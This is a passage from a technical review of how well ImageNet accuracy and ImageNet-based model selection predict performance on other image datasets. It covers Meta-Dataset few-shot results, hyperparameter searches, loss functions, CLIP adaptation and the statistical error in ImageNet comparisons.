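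Among historic designs, general quality (g) varies a lot. If g has a standard deviation of 8 points and the conflict between the datasets (a) has one of 1 point, r is 63/65, or about 0.97. Among designs from one family, g varies little. If its standard deviation is 0.5 points and a is unchanged, r is −0.6. The conflict is the same size in both cases, but large differences in general quality outweigh it in the first. Range restriction alone would not produce the reversal. Girish and colleagues' results with closely related ResNets, some of which also reversed, fit this explanation.

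The number of classes also matters, because it affects whether a feature that helps on ImageNet hurts on the target. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in its classes, labels and method of collection, but has the same number of classes and almost as many images. Judging by the results on Insects and the 100-class subset, even the 500 AnyNetX networks might have kept their order on it. ImageNot is therefore strong evidence about large web datasets with many classes, but weak evidence about a two-class inspection task with 8,000 pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite it to support their view that ImageNet rankings extend to other image-classification problems. For training from scratch, that view needs to be restricted at least to large web datasets with many classes.

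Well-known designs can also rank differently on smaller datasets than on ImageNet. Cao and colleagues compared ten of them, including transformers, using published weights for ImageNet and training from scratch on nine other datasets with 43 to 345 classes. The ρ between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other dataset, calculated from their results, ranges from −0.44 on textures to 0.47 on CIFAR-100. With only ten designs, any one of these values could be due to chance, but the accuracy lost by choosing the ImageNet winner is large. EfficientNet V2 ranked first on ImageNet but scored on average 8.6 points below the best design for each target. On textures it got 21.2%, while ShuffleNet V2, a small network that ranked ninth on ImageNet, got 43.8%.

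Some of these losses reflect the training more than the design. ConvNeXt V2 scored 84.9% on ImageNet and 6.5% on textures, which suggests that its training failed. Cao and colleagues changed the existing training procedures as little as possible, reasoning that a design that is hard to adapt is a poor choice for a practitioner. That is reasonable advice for someone with little time to tune, but it means that the scores measure a design together with its settings. Salaudeen and Hardt instead searched for new settings for every design. A user who trains from scratch on a few thousand images with the settings developed for ImageNet can probably expect results closer to those of Cao and colleagues than to those of Salaudeen and Hardt.

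## Learning new classes from a few images: the decision to validate on ImageNet only

Few-shot learning rarely leaves any images to hold back for choosing between designs, unlike training from scratch on a few thousand images. Researchers therefore choose the model earlier, using other data. In the Meta-Dataset experiments, Triantafillou and colleagues made all of these choices on ImageNet.

### Ten datasets and a rule for drawing episodes

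Meta-Dataset combines ten existing datasets: ImageNet, handwritten characters (Omniglot), aircraft, birds, textures, sketches of everyday things (Quick Draw), fungi, flowers, German traffic signs, and objects cropped from MSCOCO photographs. Eight of them have separate classes for training, validation and testing. Traffic Signs and MSCOCO are used only for testing. Researchers train a method on the training classes of either ImageNet alone or all eight datasets, then test it on 600 episodes from each of the ten.

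Every episode uses a single dataset. For most datasets, the sampling program picks between 5 and 50 classes at random. For ImageNet, it picks a concept in the WordNet hierarchy and uses up to 50 of the classes below it, so an episode may cover a narrow group of similar things or a broad mixture. For Omniglot, it picks one alphabet and then a random number of its characters.

The program then picks up to ten query images per class. The total number of labelled images is

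|S| = min{500, Σ_c ⌈β · min(100, n_c − q)⌉},

where n_c is the number of images in class c, q is the number of queries per class, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and β is a random number between 0 and 1. With ten large classes and β = 0.3, each class contributes 30 images and the total is 300. Each class gets at least one labelled image, and the program shares out the rest in proportion to class size, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Two equally large classes can therefore differ almost fourfold in labelled images.

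Such episodes are only loosely "few-shot". *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 89 labelled images per episode on Omniglot and 421 on Traffic Signs.

Triantafillou and colleagues rank the methods by accuracy on each of the ten datasets, then average each method's ranks to compare them overall. Methods share a rank on a dataset if the difference in their accuracy could be due to chance.

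### The seven methods

Triantafillou and colleagues compared two baselines, which start from a network trained as an ordinary classifier, with five methods that train on episodes.

- The k-NN baseline gives each query the label of the nearest labelled image.
- The Finetune baseline trains a new last layer on the episode's labelled images, and can adjust the rest of the network too.
- Matching networks let the labelled images vote, with more weight for those most similar to the query.
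- Prototypical networks choose the class with the nearest average.
- Relation networks use a small extra network to score the match between a query and each class average.
- MAML looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on the labelled images give a good classifier.
- Proto-MAML, the paper's own method, is MAML with a better starting point for the last layer.

The starting point comes from a prototypical network. If g is the list of features for a query and c_k is the average for class k, the squared distance between them expands to

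−‖g − c_k‖² = −‖g‖² + 2c_k·g − ‖c_k‖².

The term −‖g‖² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class is chosen. Dropping it leaves a linear classifier with weights 2c_k and bias −‖c_k‖². Proto-MAML starts from this classifier and then trains it, together with the rest of the network, on the labelled images.

Proto-MAML had the best average rank both after training on ImageNet alone (1.85) and after training on all eight datasets (1.5). Training on all eight raised every method's accuracy on Omniglot, Quick Draw and Aircraft, but lowered every method's accuracy on ImageNet. For prototypical networks, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 79.6% on Omniglot and fell from 50.5% to 44.5% on ImageNet. Anyone choosing training data by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have rejected the other datasets for every method, leaving prototypical networks almost 20 points less accurate on Omniglot's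 handwritten characters.

### What ImageNet decided, and why

Apart from the training data, Triantafillou and colleagues chose nearly everything using episodes from ImageNet's validation classes. These choices included the network architecture, the image size (84 or 126 pixels wide), the learning-rate schedule, and whether to start from random or pre-trained weights. They also included settings specific to each method, such as whether the Finetune baseline adjusts the whole network or only its last layer. The researchers did the same when they trained on all eight datasets, although the other seven had their own validation classes.

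Meta-Dataset justifies validating on ImageNet only by calling ImageNet accuracy "a good proxy for the performance on different datasets", but cites no study. Results that Kornblith and colleagues published the year before lend this some support, but they used accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their target datasets had thousands of training images. For Meta-Dataset's rule to work, the settings that give the best few-shot accuracy on some ImageNet classes must also give the best few-shot accuracy on other datasets.

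The proxy is also much narrower than ImageNet. The validation classes are all carnivores, so the settings that work best for telling a few animals apart are also used when a network learns letters and road signs. ImageNet's own test classes are all devices, so these settings have to work on very different classes even within ImageNet.

In an appendix, Triantafillou and colleagues describe validating on ImageNet alone as reasonable in the absence of earlier results, but probably not optimal, because some settings may work best on held-out ImageNet classes and not on other datasets. Pre-training is a likely example. In their experiments, starting from ImageNet-trained weights often helped on ImageNet, birds, fungi, flowers and MSCOCO, but tended to hurt on Omniglot and Quick Draw. To their surprise, it could also hurt on Aircraft.

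The researchers considered selecting models by average validation accuracy over all the datasets, but decided against it because a simple average might favour the larger datasets or the natural photographs. Neither objection is strong. Drawing the same number of episodes from each dataset would give them equal weight whatever their size. Photographs make up six of the eight datasets with validation classes, so they would have three quarters of the weight in an average, whereas they have all of it when models are validated on ImageNet alone.

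A better defence of the rule is that Meta-Dataset is meant to measure how well a method works on unfamiliar datasets. If a network trains only on ImageNet, choosing its settings on bird or fungus images uses information about test datasets that should be unfamiliar. This defence fails when the network has already trained on birds and fungi.

### Choosing among the seven methods by ImageNet accuracy

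We can calculate from the published results how much accuracy a user would lose on other datasets by choosing a method on its ImageNet accuracy. When the methods are trained on ImageNet alone, prototypical networks have the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 50.50%. The table compares them with the best method on each of the other datasets. Regret is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and ρ measures how closely the ranking of the seven methods on ImageNet matches their ranking on the target dataset.

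| Target | Best method | Its accuracy (%) | Prototypical networks (%) | Regret | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Proto-MAML | 63.37 | 59.98 | 3.39 | 0.86 |
| Aircraft | Finetune | 68.69 | 53.10 | 15.59 | 0.68 |
| Birds | Prototypical | 68.79 | 68.79 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Textures | Finetune | 69.05 | 66.56 | 2.49 | 0.68 |
| Quick Draw | Proto-MAML | 51.52 | 48.96 | 2.56 | 0.61 |
| Fungi | Proto-MAML | 39.96 | 39.71 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
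| Flowers | Proto-MAML | 87.15 | 85.27 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Traffic Signs | Finetune | 66.79 | 47.12 | 19.67 | 0.54 |
| MSCOCO | Proto-MAML | 43.74 | 41.00 | 2.74 | 0.86 |

Prototypical networks rank first on ImageNet but fifth on Traffic Signs. The Finetune baseline rises from third to first, MAML rises from fourth to second, matching networks gain one place and Proto-MAML loses one. The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 26/(7 × 48) ≈ 0.54, and 6 of the 21 pairs of methods are in the opposite order from ImageNet. The seven methods average 48.5% on Traffic Signs, so picking one at random would, on average, have been slightly better than picking the ImageNet winner. On MSCOCO, only 3 of the 21 pairs are in the opposite order.

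The rank correlation is again a poor indicator of regret. Aircraft and Textures both have a ρ of 0.68, but the regret is six times as large on Aircraft.

The loss is small for a user who wants one method for all nine targets. Proto-MAML averages 58.4% over them, the Finetune baseline 58.2% and prototypical networks 56.7%, so choosing prototypical networks gives a regret of 1.7 points. Prototypical networks have a better average rank than the Finetune baseline (2.65 against 2.9) because rank ignores the size of the gaps between methods.

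The ImageNet scores in this example come from the test classes, whereas a real selection would use the validation classes. With seven methods, ρ has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the gap between 0.54 and 0.86 means little. Prototypical networks also led only narrowly on ImageNet, with 50.50 ± 1.08 against 49.53 ± 1.05 for Proto-MAML, and the paper gives them the same rank. If Proto-MAML had led instead, the regret would have been zero on MSCOCO but still 18 points on Traffic Signs, far more than the uncertainty in the scores. Every method's settings had already been selected on ImageNet, so the table cannot show how the methods would compare after validation on other images.

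### Why traffic signs differ

The Finetune baseline may do well on traffic signs because it can train extensively on the new images, while prototypical networks rely on the features they already have. Li, Liu and Bilen (2021) test this more cleanly in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* by keeping the trained network the same and varying only how it is adapted to the new images. They add adapters, which are small extra layers trained on the episode's labelled images, and a linear transformation of the final features.

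| Target | Without adaptation (%) | With adaptation (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.8 | 59.5 | 3.7 |
| MSCOCO | 53.5 | 59.0 | 5.5 |
| Aircraft | 49.5 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| Traffic Signs | 47.4 | 82.5 | 35.1 |

The network in this table is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Its features already suit other ImageNet classes, so adapting them helps little with those. The adapters would still have scored higher on ImageNet, but the size of that gain would not have shown how much they help on traffic signs.

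In another experiment, they took a network trained on all eight datasets and fine-tuned all its weights on each episode. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 55.9%, a change within the margin of error, while accuracy on Traffic Signs rose from 49.8% to 86.1%. Someone who used ImageNet accuracy to decide whether to fine-tune would probably have decided against it and missed the 36-point gain on Traffic Signs. However, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on fungi by almost 9 points.

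Traffic Signs scores can be inflated because the dataset contains runs of 30 video frames of the same physical sign. If a program reads the frames in order, nearly identical ones can end up among both the labelled images and the queries, which makes the task too easy. Li and colleagues used shuffled data, so this flaw cannot explain the benefit of adaptation in their results.

Their paper also compares seven methods, old and new, that use a ResNet-18 trained only on ImageNet. The ρ between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the nine other datasets, calculated from their scores, is 0.82. The adapters come first on both, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy would also have given the highest average accuracy on the other datasets. However, researchers tend to publish a new method when it does well across the whole benchmark, so the rankings of published methods are probably more consistent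 across datasets than those of the candidates in an ordinary search.

### Standard ImageNet accuracy as a guide

Most users of a ready-made network know only its standard accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Luo and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts few-shot accuracy on the Meta-Dataset datasets other than ImageNet. They compared 36 networks trained with ImageNet labels, from VGG to ConvNeXt, and 32 self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet images without labels. They kept the weights fixed and assigned each query image to the class whose example images had the nearest average features.

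Luo and colleagues found that, for the supervised networks, few-shot error on aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers fell as ImageNet error fell to about 23%, roughly the best level of 2017, then rose as ImageNet error fell further. They found no clear relation on Omniglot, Quick Draw and Traffic Signs. For the self-supervised networks, higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher few-shot accuracy. They conclude that progress on ImageNet has overfitted to ImageNet for supervised networks, and that ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor of few-shot accuracy for self-supervised ones.

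The detailed scores support the finding about supervised networks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average few-shot accuracy is 0.74 across 22 networks with ImageNet accuracy below 77%, but −0.74 across 13 stronger ones. ConvNeXt-L has the highest ImageNet accuracy of these 35 networks, at 83.7%, but averages 76.6% on the few-shot tasks, lower than every other network except VGG-11. RegNetY-1.6GF, a much smaller network with 76.0% on ImageNet, averages 81.5%, so the regret from choosing ConvNeXt-L is 4.9 points.

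The contrast with self-supervised networks is less convincing. Their ImageNet scores span a far wider range, from 21% to 77%, and the weak networks produce most of the correlation. Among the 12 networks that score above 72%, the correlation is −0.36, which is compatible with no relation. The network with the highest ImageNet score, EsViT with a Swin-B network, averages 77.8% on the few-shot tasks, against 83.3% for the best, DINO with a ViT-S/8. This regret of 5.6 points is slightly larger than the regret for supervised networks.

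Comparing smaller and larger networks within a family shows the same reversal in both groups.

| Family, smallest to largest | Training | Change in ImageNet accuracy | Change in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY, 1.6GF to 32GF | Supervised | +3.8 | −1.2 |
| Swin, T to B | Supervised | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| ConvNeXt, T to L | Supervised | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| iBOT, ViT-S to ViT-L | Self-supervised | +3.3 | −2.7 |
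| EsViT, Swin-T to Swin-B | Self-supervised | +3.0 | −3.5 |

Some changes that improve accuracy on ImageNet also improve it on the few-shot tasks. Dividing the image into finer patches, for example, raises the accuracy of DINO's small transformer by 4.5 points on ImageNet and 1.8 points on the few-shot tasks.

### Two ways of measuring ImageNet accuracy

Luo and colleagues also measured ImageNet accuracy differently for supervised and self-supervised networks. For supervised networks, they used the network's own 1,000-class output. Self-supervised networks have no such output, so the researchers labelled each validation image by its nearest neighbours among 500,000 training images. Like the few-shot test, this method measures how well images of the same class cluster in the fixed features. It may therefore predict few-shot accuracy better than the 1,000-class output does, for reasons unrelated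 to how the network was trained.

Few-shot accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images is the one measure in the paper that is the same for both groups. For the 13 strongest supervised networks, its correlation with average few-shot accuracy on other datasets is about 0.05, compared with −0.74 for standard accuracy. Choosing the supervised network by this measure would have selected one of two Swin networks, with a regret of just over 2 points instead of 4.9. For the self-supervised networks, the choice and the regret stay the same. The reversal among strong supervised networks therefore depends partly on which ImageNet score is used. This shared measure is crude, though, because those 13 networks all score between 97.9% and 99.3% on it.

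This matters for Meta-Dataset, whose validation score is also a few-shot score, measured on classes the network has never seen. The findings of Luo and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against choosing a ready-made network by its published accuracy than against Meta-Dataset's rule.

### What could cause the reversal

A network can become more accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without learning features that suit new ones. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the amount of ImageNet training data. For supervised networks, adding images per class soon stopped reducing the error on new classes, but adding more classes kept reducing it. On Omniglot and a skin lesion dataset, additional ImageNet data eventually made the supervised networks worse. A network may improve on ImageNet partly by discarding details that it does not need for the ImageNet classes, and a new class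 may depend on those details.

Training recipes are another possible explanation. Luo and colleagues downloaded pretrained supervised networks, so newer designs came with newer recipes. Kornblith and colleagues had found that label smoothing and similar choices raise ImageNet accuracy slightly but damage fixed features. This could explain why all four ConvNeXt networks do badly. Without them, the correlation among the strong supervised networks weakens from −0.74 to −0.41, and with only nine networks left, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Recipes are less likely to explain the declines within families, where training usually differs less.

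Fine-tuning might also change the result. Luo and colleagues argue it wouldn't, because two dozen trained networks ranked in roughly the same order under eight ways of adapting them to new classes. But their test counts two networks as correctly ordered whenever their error margins overlap, and it includes no ConvNeXt or RegNet. Fine-tuning also helped a larger network more in that test, with Swin-B's lead over ResNet-50 growing from 1.1 points with class averages to 3.2 points after fine-tuning.

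### A wider set of networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested 491 public networks, including many newer transformers. Their main question was whether networks that judge similarity as people do learn better from few examples, but they also report how ImageNet accuracy correlates with accuracy after one labelled image per class. The correlation was 0.68 on CIFAR-100, 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and 0.07 on MNIST (handwritten digits). (The appendix prints "CIFAR10" for the first, but the experiments use CIFAR-100.)

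Like ImageNet, CIFAR-100 contains photographs of everyday things, and many of its classes, such as lions and tractors, are also ImageNet classes. The networks have therefore already learned many of the "new" classes. For clothes and digits, ImageNet accuracy accounts for at most 1% of the variation. Part of that gap may be noise, because with one labelled image for each of ten classes, the result depends heavily on which ten images are used.

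## What tuning hyperparameters on ImageNet does to accuracy elsewhere

The Meta-Dataset results don't show what validating on other images would have changed. Saikia, Brox and Schmid (2020) tested this in *Optimized Generic Feature Learning for Few-shot Classification across Domains* by always training on ImageNet and varying only the images they used to choose hyperparameters.

### The search

The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, as an ordinary classifier on Meta-Dataset's ImageNet training classes. They then froze its weights and tested its features on few-shot episodes from the validation classes of one or more datasets. In each episode, they fitted either a linear classifier or a nearest-centroid classifier, which compares each image's features with class averages, as a prototypical network does. The validation score was the average accuracy over many episodes.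 The network never trained on the validation images, so they could affect it only through the choice of hyperparameters.

The main search covered five settings:

- the optimiser, either SGD or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight;
- the initial learning rate, from 0.0001 to 0.05;
- the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights;
- the number of updates between reductions of the learning rate;
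- the batch size, meaning the number of images per update, from 4 to 64.

A larger search added augmentation: how many of ten distortions to apply at once, and how strongly to apply each.

The search program, BOHB, saves computing time by stopping poor settings early. It trains many settings briefly, keeps the best third, trains those for longer, and repeats until a few have used the full training budget. Once it has enough results, it models where good and bad settings lie and proposes new ones from the promising regions. Saikia and colleagues ran it for 35 rounds on 30 to 40 GPUs.

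### Default settings against tuned ones

They first compared settings tuned on ImageNet with the defaults from published few-shot code and with random draws from the same search ranges.

| Few-shot classifier | Settings | ImageNet (%) | Nine other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | Default | 46.72 | 56.34 |
| Nearest centroid | Random, mean of 15 | 46.52 | 55.26 |
| Nearest centroid | Tuned on ImageNet | 51.92 | 59.96 |
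| Linear | Default | 22.78 | 26.77 |
| Linear | Random, mean of 15 | 36.35 | 42.11 |
| Linear | Tuned on ImageNet | 50.60 | 57.98 |

With the nearest-centroid classifier, tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy by 5.2 points on ImageNet's own test classes and 3.6 points on the other datasets, so about 70% of the gain carried over. With the linear classifier, the gain was 28 points on ImageNet and 31 elsewhere, mainly because the default settings were so poor that random ones beat them by about 15 points on the other datasets. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the starting settings, and someone who starts with poor ones can expect ImageNet tuning to help on other images too.

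### Validating on the target's own domain

Saikia and colleagues repeated the search with validation episodes from Omniglot, Quick Draw or Birds. The table gives test accuracy with the nearest-centroid classifier.

| Validation images | ImageNet (%) | Omniglot (%) | Quick Draw (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.92 | 67.57 | 50.33 | 70.69 |
| Omniglot | 49.60 | 72.03 | 53.81 | 68.51 |
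| Quick Draw | 50.56 | 67.86 | 54.50 | 69.87 |
| Birds | 52.08 | 68.43 | 51.87 | 72.10 |

Validating on the target domain instead of ImageNet raised accuracy by 4.5 points on Omniglot, 4.2 on Quick Draw and 1.4 on Birds. Saikia and colleagues attribute the small gain on Birds to ImageNet's many bird pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.3 points after validation on Omniglot and 1.4 after validation on Quick Draw, but did not fall after validation on Birds.

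With the linear classifier, the gains were 2.2, 4.9 and 2.1 points, but the losses were larger. Validating on Quick Draw lowered ImageNet accuracy from 50.6% to 44.6% and Birds accuracy from 67.7% to 61.3%. Settings chosen for one domain can thus substantially lower accuracy in another, even though the network always trains on the same ImageNet pictures.

### Mixed and unseen domains

A user who expects several kinds of image might validate on a mixture. Saikia and colleagues drew validation episodes from seven datasets (Omniglot, Aircraft, Birds, Textures, Quick Draw, Fungi and Flowers) and tested on other classes from the same seven. Average accuracy was 63.73%, compared with 62.82% after validation on ImageNet. Some datasets changed by more than this average gain of 0.9 points. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on Quick Draw, 2.6 on Aircraft and 2.2 on Textures, but fell by 1.8 on Birds and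 1.0 on Fungi. Validating on a mixture selects one set of hyperparameters for all domains, so each domain gains less than it would from its own search.

Combining the predictions of the 20 best networks from each search nearly eliminated the difference. Average accuracy was 68.85% with the mixture and 68.72% with ImageNet. Combining networks raised accuracy by more than five points in both cases, far more than changing the validation images did.

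In their hardest test, Saikia and colleagues measured accuracy on datasets that appeared in neither training nor validation. They split the benchmark in four ways, each with five datasets for validation and four others for testing, and ran a hyperparameter search for each split. The resulting networks averaged 60.22% accuracy on the unseen datasets, compared with 59.96% for the network validated on ImageNet alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points on Traffic Signs and fell by 2.6 on Birds. In this experiment, validating on varied images gave no clear advantage on domains outside the validation set.

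### How much one search can prove

Each accuracy is an average over 600 episodes, with a margin of error of about ±1 point. If the two scores being compared come from independent episodes, the gain from validating on the target is 4.5 ± 1.7 points on Omniglot, 4.2 ± 1.5 on Quick Draw and 1.4 ± 1.3 on Birds.

For averages over several datasets, the paper reports the average of the individual margins of error, which overstates the uncertainty because independent errors partly cancel. The 0.9-point gain from the seven-dataset mixture has a margin of about ±0.5 points, so drawing different episodes would probably not erase it. The 0.26-point gain on unseen datasets is well within its margin.

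These margins leave out random variation in the search and in training, and there was only one search for each condition. The four splits hint at how large that variation might be. None of them used road signs for validation, yet the four resulting networks scored from 52.7% to 57.9% on Traffic Signs, though some of that range may come from their different validation sets. On MSCOCO, the same four networks scored within one point of each other.

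Adding augmentation to the settings being searched lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 50.8% on ImageNet and from 62.8% to 61.7% on the seven other datasets. Saikia and colleagues suspect that ImageNet is varied enough to make extra augmentation unnecessary for a ResNet-18. But a search that can choose mild augmentation should not do worse because it has more options. It may have missed the best settings, or chosen some that suited the validation classes (all carnivores) better than the test classes. Either way, changes of about one point can arise without any change of validation data, which is another reason for caution about the mixture's gain of similar size.

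The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For Omniglot, Quick Draw and Birds, the target's own validation set gave the highest accuracy of the four, with both classifiers. If the best validation set in each of these six comparisons were random, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 4,000.

These results all come from one small network with frozen features. A larger network might be more or less sensitive to its hyperparameters, and fine-tuning on thousands of target images could remove some of the differences.

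### Why the best settings differ

Some hyperparameter settings, such as a learning rate so high that each update overshoots, stop a network from learning much, and avoiding them helps on every dataset. Saikia and colleagues found that randomising the optimiser, learning rate and related settings changed validation accuracy more than randomising the augmentation did. Such failures can be detected on ImageNet as well as on any other dataset, which explains why tuning there helped so widely.

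Once a search has discarded the failures, the remaining candidates differ more in which image changes they train the network to ignore. Random flipping trains it to give mirror images the same label, which is right for dogs but wrong for "keep left" and "keep right" signs. Changing the colours of training images may help a network recognise cars of any colour but hurt it on mushrooms that differ mainly in colour. The effect of these choices on ImageNet accuracy depends on how well they suit ImageNet's classes. AugMix may be a mild example, since training with it improved Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet but not on camera traps.

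Regularisation can have the same effect. For example, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared several strengths of weight decay in four language models. The strength that gave the best results after further training on new tasks changed the original models' average benchmark accuracy by at most one point compared with the weakest setting. Someone tuning on those benchmarks would have had little reason to choose it.

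The best point to stop training also depends on the use. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a conflict in large-scale training between features that summarise a whole image and features that describe its parts. *HERO* (2026), a paper on a network for microscope slides, describes how long training kept improving the whole-image features while the local ones got worse. A classification score would favour longer training, even if the user wanted to outline tumours. *HERO* corrected for this by keeping the later network's local features close to those of an earlier version.

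### Loss functions that raise ImageNet accuracy

The loss function, the quantity that training minimises, gives the clearest example of a conflict between the best choice for ImageNet and the best choice for other datasets. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight times each. They tuned each loss and its stopping point on 50,046 held-out ImageNet training images, so they used only ImageNet for selection. They then tested transfer to eight other datasets, both by fitting linear probes and by fine-tuning the networks.

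Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss, penalises a low probability for the correct class. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax compares only the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's weights. A logit penalty discourages large raw scores.

| Loss | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Birds, probe (%) | Cars, probe (%) | Eight datasets, fine-tuned (%) |
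|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.43 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 85.1 |

Plain softmax had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine loss functions but gave the best fixed features on most datasets. Sigmoid and cosine softmax tied for the highest ImageNet accuracy, but on cars, features from one were 4 points less accurate than softmax's, and features from the other were 24 points less accurate.

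Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference between losses. The best loss then beat softmax by only 0.2 points on average, which could be chance. Networks trained with different losses had similar early layers and differed mainly in the last third, which fine-tuning changes most.

Kornblith and colleagues trace the harm to class separation, which they define as

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

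where d_within is the average distance between the features of two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between images from any classes. (This R² does not describe the fit of a line.) If the distances are 0.26 and 0.40, R² is 0.35. An R² of 1 would mean that all images of a class have identical features. That is convenient for telling ImageNet's classes apart, but it erases differences within a class, such as those between two models of sports car.

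The temperature in cosine softmax is a hyperparameter that divides the similarity scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Changing it directly shows the conflict between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy elsewhere.

| Temperature | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Cars, probe (%) | Flowers, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.24 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
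| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.56 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.77 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

ImageNet accuracy does not change visibly between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, so a search on ImageNet would choose between them by chance. That choice changes accuracy by 19 points on both cars and flowers. The best temperature for cars lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points, so an ImageNet search would reject it.

The best loss depends on the use as well as on the images. Clustering each class more tightly helps when the classes stay the same. On shifted images of the original classes, cosine softmax beat plain softmax, with 65.8% against 65.0% on ImageNetV2 and 24.8% against 21.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. Several alternative losses also did slightly better than softmax on the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. On chest X-rays, where the classes are entirely new, plain softmax gave significantly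 better probes than every other loss for four of five findings and tied for the best on the fifth.

Kornblith and colleagues measured probe accuracy every six passes through ImageNet, and on most datasets softmax had the highest accuracy throughout training. The choice of when to stop training therefore does not explain these results.

### Large pre-trained models

Most CLIP users adapt the pretrained model with a few labelled images per class, using methods that have their own hyperparameters. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) tested whether settings chosen on one dataset work on another. They used 11 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of textures, satellite images and aircraft. For each of three published methods, they found the settings that worked best on one dataset's whole test set, then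 applied them to another dataset.

The methods often did worse than a plain linear probe that starts from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes, by up to 21%. That figure is the worst case over all pairs of datasets, so it doesn't measure the typical loss from tuning on ImageNet. But the researchers used so many labels to choose each source's settings that noisy selection is unlikely to explain the losses; the settings suited some datasets and not others. The researchers have an interest in this result, because their paper also proposes a competing method that needs no such tuning.

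Other work on CLIP also suggests that the best hyperparameters depend on the dataset. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021), which introduced one of the three methods, reports that the best mix of old and new features differs between datasets, and selects the mix separately for each one. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses learning rates ten times as high on satellite images as on its other datasets. Settings tuned elsewhere may not suit ImageNet either. *microCLIP* (2025) tuned on a dataset of textures and applied the result to 13 datasets, but lowered the learning rate for ImageNet and two other large, varied collections. A badly wrong learning rate can ruin training on any dataset, but the best value still differs between them.

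In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead chose the fine-tuning settings by accuracy on at most 1,000 images from a shifted distribution. Their search also set the weights of nine loss and penalty terms. AutoFT beat the previous best method by 6.0% on camera-trap photographs and by 1.5% on satellite images. The larger choice of losses may account for part of these gains.

### How small a difference ImageNet can detect

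The temperature example raises a practical problem: many settings are nearly tied on ImageNet, and chance can pick the winner. If a network's true accuracy is p and we test it on n images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a network with 85% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points. If two such networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.23 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of more than roughly 0.45 points.

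Two networks are normally tested on the same images, so their accuracies can be compared with a paired test. Only images that exactly one network classifies correctly help show which is better. If these make up a share q of the n test images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/n). For q = 5% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it is 0.10 percentage points.

Networks disagree more than you would expect from their accuracies. Among the ResNet-50 networks of Kornblith and colleagues, even the most similar pair gave different answers on 13.9% of validation images. The share of images that only one of the two classifies correctly, q, cannot exceed 13.9%, so the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is at most 0.17 points, compared with 0.27 if they had been tested on separate images.

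A paired test removes part of the sampling error, but it cannot remove the variation between training runs. In the same study, accuracy varied between random starts with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points for each loss. If 20 equally good settings get one run each, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 points, the best will on average appear about 0.3 points better than the typical one. Repeating the leading runs reduces this error, but using more validation images does not.

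*LE-GDA* (2026) points out that the public code for an earlier CLIP method selects one setting on the same 50,000 ImageNet images that it uses for evaluation. *LE-GDA* instead splits the images of each class, using 10 for selection and 40 for evaluation. This prevents chance gains during selection from inflating the final score, but it makes the selection noisier. With the 10,000 selection images, the standard error at 85% accuracy is 0.36 points.

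### Wrong labels and re-annotation

Sampling error doesn't account for wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images, using seven trained annotators who could consult suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class.

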